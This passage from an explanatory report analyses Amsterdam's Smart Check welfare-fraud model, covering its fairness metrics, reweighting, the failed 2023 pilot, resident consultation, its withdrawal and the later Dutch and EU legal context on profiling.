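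Finally, an organisation may publish good reasons but give nobody a way to contest them. Rotterdam's model combined hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a person. El Aazani and colleagues point out that the city could explain why it selected someone only by saying how many trees had picked her because of her age and how many because of her living situation, which she could hardly dispute. With a simpler model, the city could tell her that it selected people in a certain age range who live with a housemate, and she could reply that she lives alone.

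An appeal route can also exist officially without working in practice. It probably doesn't work if the fraud department decides all the appeals, if the letter about an investigation doesn't mention appeals, or if thousands of flags have led to no successful appeals. Even a working appeal route may not make an unpopular system acceptable. Dong and colleagues told some British participants that claimants could challenge a wrongful rejection. These participants believed it, but they were not significantly more willing to let AI decide. Appeals are still worth having because they correct mistakes, and because a run of successful ones may be the first evidence that the council should reconsider its decision.

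## A worked case, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed and tested a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city checked the model for bias, consulted representatives of welfare recipients, and withdrew it after a disappointing pilot. The city also gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw access to the project, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how it chose a fairness measure.

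European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement the first of its kind, as far as its reporters know. The arrangement depended on trust, and officials couldn't exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results, although the differences didn't change the overall findings.

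### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city policy adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over this first screening and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

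The model was meant partly to protect welfare recipients, who have to pay back any money they receive in excess. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

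Smart Check used 15 features, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that lets officials see how much each feature raised or lowered a score. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One official then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the final decision.

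The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of cases.

### The first model's results

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
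| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but honest applicants were more likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch. An official could have cited the second row to deny bias against foreigners, and a critic could have cited any other row to allege it.

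The table also reveals the base rates. Because the false positive share counts wrong flags against everyone and the rate counts them against honest people only, dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of honest people, and

labelled base rate = 1 − (false positive share / false positive rate).

For Dutch applicants this is 1 − (13.70 / 25.86), or about 47 percent. For non-Dutch applicants it is 1 − (17.68 / 43.88), or about 60 percent. Subtracting the wrong flags from all flags then gives detection rates of about 44 percent for Dutch applicants and 59 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

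With these base rates, Chouldechova's equation implies that if precision and detection rates had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have been about 1.7 times the rate for Dutch applicants. The actual ratio was also about 1.7, because two differences between the groups almost cancelled out. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were somewhat more precise, which lowered their false positive rate, but the model also detected a larger share of their bad applications, which raised it.

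The size of the gap therefore depends almost entirely on the labelled base rates. If officials labelled foreigners' applications "investigation worthy" more readily, part of the difference between 47 and 60 percent came from their judgements. The city could have checked this by asking other officials to relabel a sample of files without seeing the applicants' nationality.

### A share that looks like a rate

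Lighthouse Reports states that people without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly selected. This matches the false positive shares, which were 17.68 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 percent for Dutch applicants, a ratio of about 1.3. But among honest applicants, the model flagged 43.88 percent of those without Dutch citizenship and 25.86 percent of those with it, so an honest non-Dutch applicant was 70 percent more likely to be flagged. The published account sometimes calls the shares "rates", and a reader who took 30 percent as the difference in an honest person's risk would underestimate it by more than half.

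The city chose to equalise the share, and Lighthouse Reports gives two reasons. Officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups, because an investigation can seriously harm someone who has done nothing wrong. They also thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

These reasons explain why the city rejected the false discovery rate, but not why it preferred the share to the false positive rate. Suppose the city had fully equalised the share, wrongly flagging 15 percent of each group. With base rates of 47 and 60 percent, it would have flagged 28 percent of honest Dutch applicants and 37 percent of honest non-Dutch applicants. When the shares are equal, honest applicants face a higher risk of wrongful investigation in the group where they make up a smaller proportion. A city worried about harm to honest individuals has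 more reason to equalise the false positive rate.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) contains a decision tree, adapted from one by the University of Chicago, that distinguishes between the two measures. For punitive interventions, users choose the false positive share if they are most concerned about everyone in a group, and the false positive rate if they are most concerned about people who don't warrant intervention.

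An earlier question in the tree is whether the user trusts the labels. If not, the tree leads to counterfactual fairness instead of any measure based on errors. The city had admitted that its labels were partly subjective, yet it used an error-based measure. This choice is understandable, because counterfactual fairness requires a causal model that the city would have struggled to defend, but it made checking the labels more urgent.

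The choice between share and rate may have mattered less among real applicants. If 6 percent of Dutch applications and 8 percent of non-Dutch ones warranted investigation, wrongly flagging 15 percent of all applications in each group would give a false positive rate of about 16 percent in both. The two measures are close when few applications warrant investigation, because the share is calculated over all applications and the rate over only those that don't warrant it.

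### Reweighting the data

In 2022 the city also found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tried to correct only the biases related to nationality.

It did this by changing how much each past case counted in training:

| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
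|---|---|---|
| Labelled investigation worthy | Counts more | Counts less |
| Labelled not investigation worthy | Counts less | Counts more |

This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, so the model was less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal.

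Other results got worse. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and that gap grew too. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, so officials wouldn't have noticed the wider gap for parents.

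Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials about this sort of problem. Even if reweighting reduced bias against migrants overall, the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Nobody can test every such subgroup, but the city already had data on parents.

Reweighting was also hard to reconcile with how the city measured success. It was meant to keep the model from learning part of the recorded difference between nationalities, but the city still tested the model as if every label were true. If officials had judged non-Western applicants too harshly, some of the flags counted as correct were wrong, and the reweighted model was less fair than it looked.

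### Does improving one measure have to worsen another?

Lighthouse Reports compares the city's experience to a game of whack-a-mole. It says that when base rates differ, reducing bias under one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it under another.

The first model's figures are enough to test that statement. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, with base rates still at 47 and 60 percent, and a more accurate model makes 240 correct and 100 wrong flags among the Dutch applicants, and 330 correct and 120 wrong flags among the non-Dutch applicants.

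| | First model (Dutch / non-Dutch) | Gap in points | Better model (Dutch / non-Dutch) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% / 53.0% | 18.5 | 34.0% / 45.0% | 11.0 |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% / 33.3% | 6.3 | 29.4% / 26.7% | 2.7 |
| False positive share | 13.7% / 17.7% | 4.0 | 10.0% / 12.0% | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% / 43.9% | 18.0 | 18.9% / 29.8% | 10.9 |

All four gaps shrink, and the better model finds slightly more bad applications in total. The statement is therefore false as a general rule, and the impossibility theorems don't imply it.

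Lighthouse Reports is right about what happened in Amsterdam, though, and the use of reweighting helps explain it. Reweighting gives a model no new information about anyone, so it can do little except move errors from one group to another. To reduce all the gaps at once, the city would probably have needed better data or more reliable labels.

### The pilot

In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications. Sources disagree about when the pilot began, but it ended that summer.

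According to Lighthouse Reports, the city had built the model to reduce investigations, but it led to more of them, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than the ones caseworkers started. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had earlier found the same pattern among its caseworkers.

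Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes the pilot more favourably, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing, because it rests on counts that the city supplied and because the project's own staff were uncomfortable continuing.

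The two accounts may disagree less about bias than they seem to. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, a relative difference of 22 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A pilot of this size could therefore show a worrying pattern without establishing that it would persist. The model was also hard to compare with caseworkers because, according to Lighthouse Reports, it had fully replaced their screening during the pilot.

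### Faults that a different measure would not have fixed

The conflict between definitions doesn't explain why the pilot increased investigations or why the bias changed direction.

The extra investigations probably came from the threshold. A cut-off of 0.56 may be sensible when half the files warrant investigation, but not for ordinary applicants. If 7 percent of applications warranted investigation and the first model's detection and false positive rates for Dutch applicants stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 31 of every 1,000 applicants and wrongly flag about 240. Nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong, compared with four in ten in the table of results. The pilot didn't go that badly, but the example shows that a model can keep the same error rates and still become much less useful when the base rate falls.

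Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but the model would also have missed more errors, and the change would not have explained the reversed bias.

The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. The city had calculated the weights from old investigations, so if the recorded difference between nationalities was smaller among people applying in 2023, the same weights could have shifted too many errors onto Dutch applicants. Inconsistent labelling and chance could also have contributed. Lighthouse Reports considers the cause of the decline in performance hard to determine, and nobody has shown which factor mattered most.

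These faults need different remedies. Setting a new threshold requires data from ordinary applicants, doubtful labels need a second opinion, and a change in the population requires repeated testing. The city could have done much of this without affecting anyone, by scoring applications in the background while caseworkers continued to make the decisions. It had done something similar before the pilot, when investigators re-examined flagged applications from 2021 and 2022 without consequences for the applicants.

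### Who was consulted, and what they said

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved the project. The Participation Council did not approve it. This advisory committee had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups.

Officials first presented Smart Check to the committee in late 2021, explaining its purpose, data and bias analysis. After two more meetings, the committee wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It had three main objections:

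- Using variables such as year of birth to predict wrongdoing was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city responded to the first objection by removing age and other variables. It took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but went ahead with the pilot. Neither Openresearch.amsterdam nor the Pulitzer Center describes a discussion with the committee about which fairness measure to use, although the city's handbook recommends discussing that choice with a representative sample of the people affected.

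Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the committee would ever have supported Smart Check and thought the group had "too much emotion". He may have been right about its vote, but that didn't answer the committee's argument. A person can accept that a model is unbiased and still think that screening every applicant to find a few cheats is excessive. The city could reasonably have replied that caseworkers already screened everyone and that a good model would lead to fewer investigations, which the pilot could test.

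Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that participation played a "crucial role" in developing the model. Participation was crucial in choosing the variables, but the city rejected the committee's advice not to build the model and stopped only after its own test went wrong. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime committee member, told reporters that the committee had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination.

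### How defensible was the pilot?

Amsterdam was more open than most cities, which counts in its favor by the standard of public defensibility. It listed Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register and gave the journalists code and documents when they asked.

However, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry says only that the model treats groups "more equally" than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It doesn't name the false positive share or explain why the city chose it. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use, but it still lists the benefits the city expected before the pilot and gives no results. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that registrations in general are incomplete.

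The pilot was weakest on authority. The elected city council learned about the project in March 2023, after years of development and in the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, thought the council was clearly "being informed" and not asked to vote. The council couldn't have knowingly delegated the choice of fairness measure to officials before it had heard of the model. Councils may often pay little attention to such technology. *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good work*, which examined a large Dutch city's council records from 2016 to 2023, found that councillors rarely discussed data-driven technology in welfare.

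Applicants also had little opportunity to challenge the system. The register describes checks by three officials, which could protect people from a mistaken flag, but it doesn't mention any way for an applicant to contest one. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". The Participation Council could object to the policy, but its advice wasn't binding.

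### Was withdrawal a defensible resolution?

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to end the pilot. He said afterwards that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". After a committee discussion and a technical session, the council agreed to the decision in April 2024.

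This decision was easier to defend than the decision to start. An accountable politician made it in public, elected members had time to examine the evidence, and applicants of any nationality could recognise the reason as relevant. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city could reasonably have kept testing it in the background, but after these results it had no good case for letting the model affect real applicants.

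The decision was a less satisfactory answer to the question of how the city should select people for investigation. Amsterdam returned to using caseworkers, and its own analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, described the withdrawal as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

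The city also held the model to a standard that its caseworkers couldn't meet either. Groot Wassink stopped the model because officials couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. If the city had set a tolerance beforehand, say a gap of no more than 3 percentage points in false positive rates, it could have applied it to both the model and the caseworkers. It might still have rejected the model, since replacing one biased process with another that is no more effective costs money and gains little. But it would also have had to address the caseworkers' bias.

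Withdrawing Smart Check was therefore defensible, but it did not settle whether the wider system was fair. Van der Vliet's committee had always said that the existing process discriminated as well.

### Later reactions and current practice

The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. She also worried that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, and that officials were too eager to move on.

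A similar model would now face more legal scrutiny. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) uses Smart Check as one of two test cases for people's legal protection against profiling. EU data protection law generally prohibits decisions based solely on profiling if they significantly affect someone, unless a law specifically allows them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself count as such a decision, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

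The Dutch state's lawyers concluded that selecting people for extra checks probably counted too, which would have made much of the government's profiling unlawful. The data protection authority took a milder view in October 2024, advising that public bodies could use risk profiling without a specific law if they met five conditions. These include investigating and countering the risk of discrimination, having a person meaningfully review each case, and making the profiling sufficiently known to those affected. The government accepted this advice, but Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Amsterdam commission that had approved Smart Check, argues that the authority overlooked further requirements in European human rights law. Smart Check would have had difficulty meeting even the five conditions, because officials could not rule out discrimination after the pilot.

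In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said of using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore." De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

Amsterdam has since put a model to a somewhat similar use. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry, since July 2025 an algorithm has helped to process applications for local tax relief from residents with low incomes and savings. It selects the applications that qualify, and an official makes the final decision. Because selection helps the applicant, the most important errors are failures to select eligible people.
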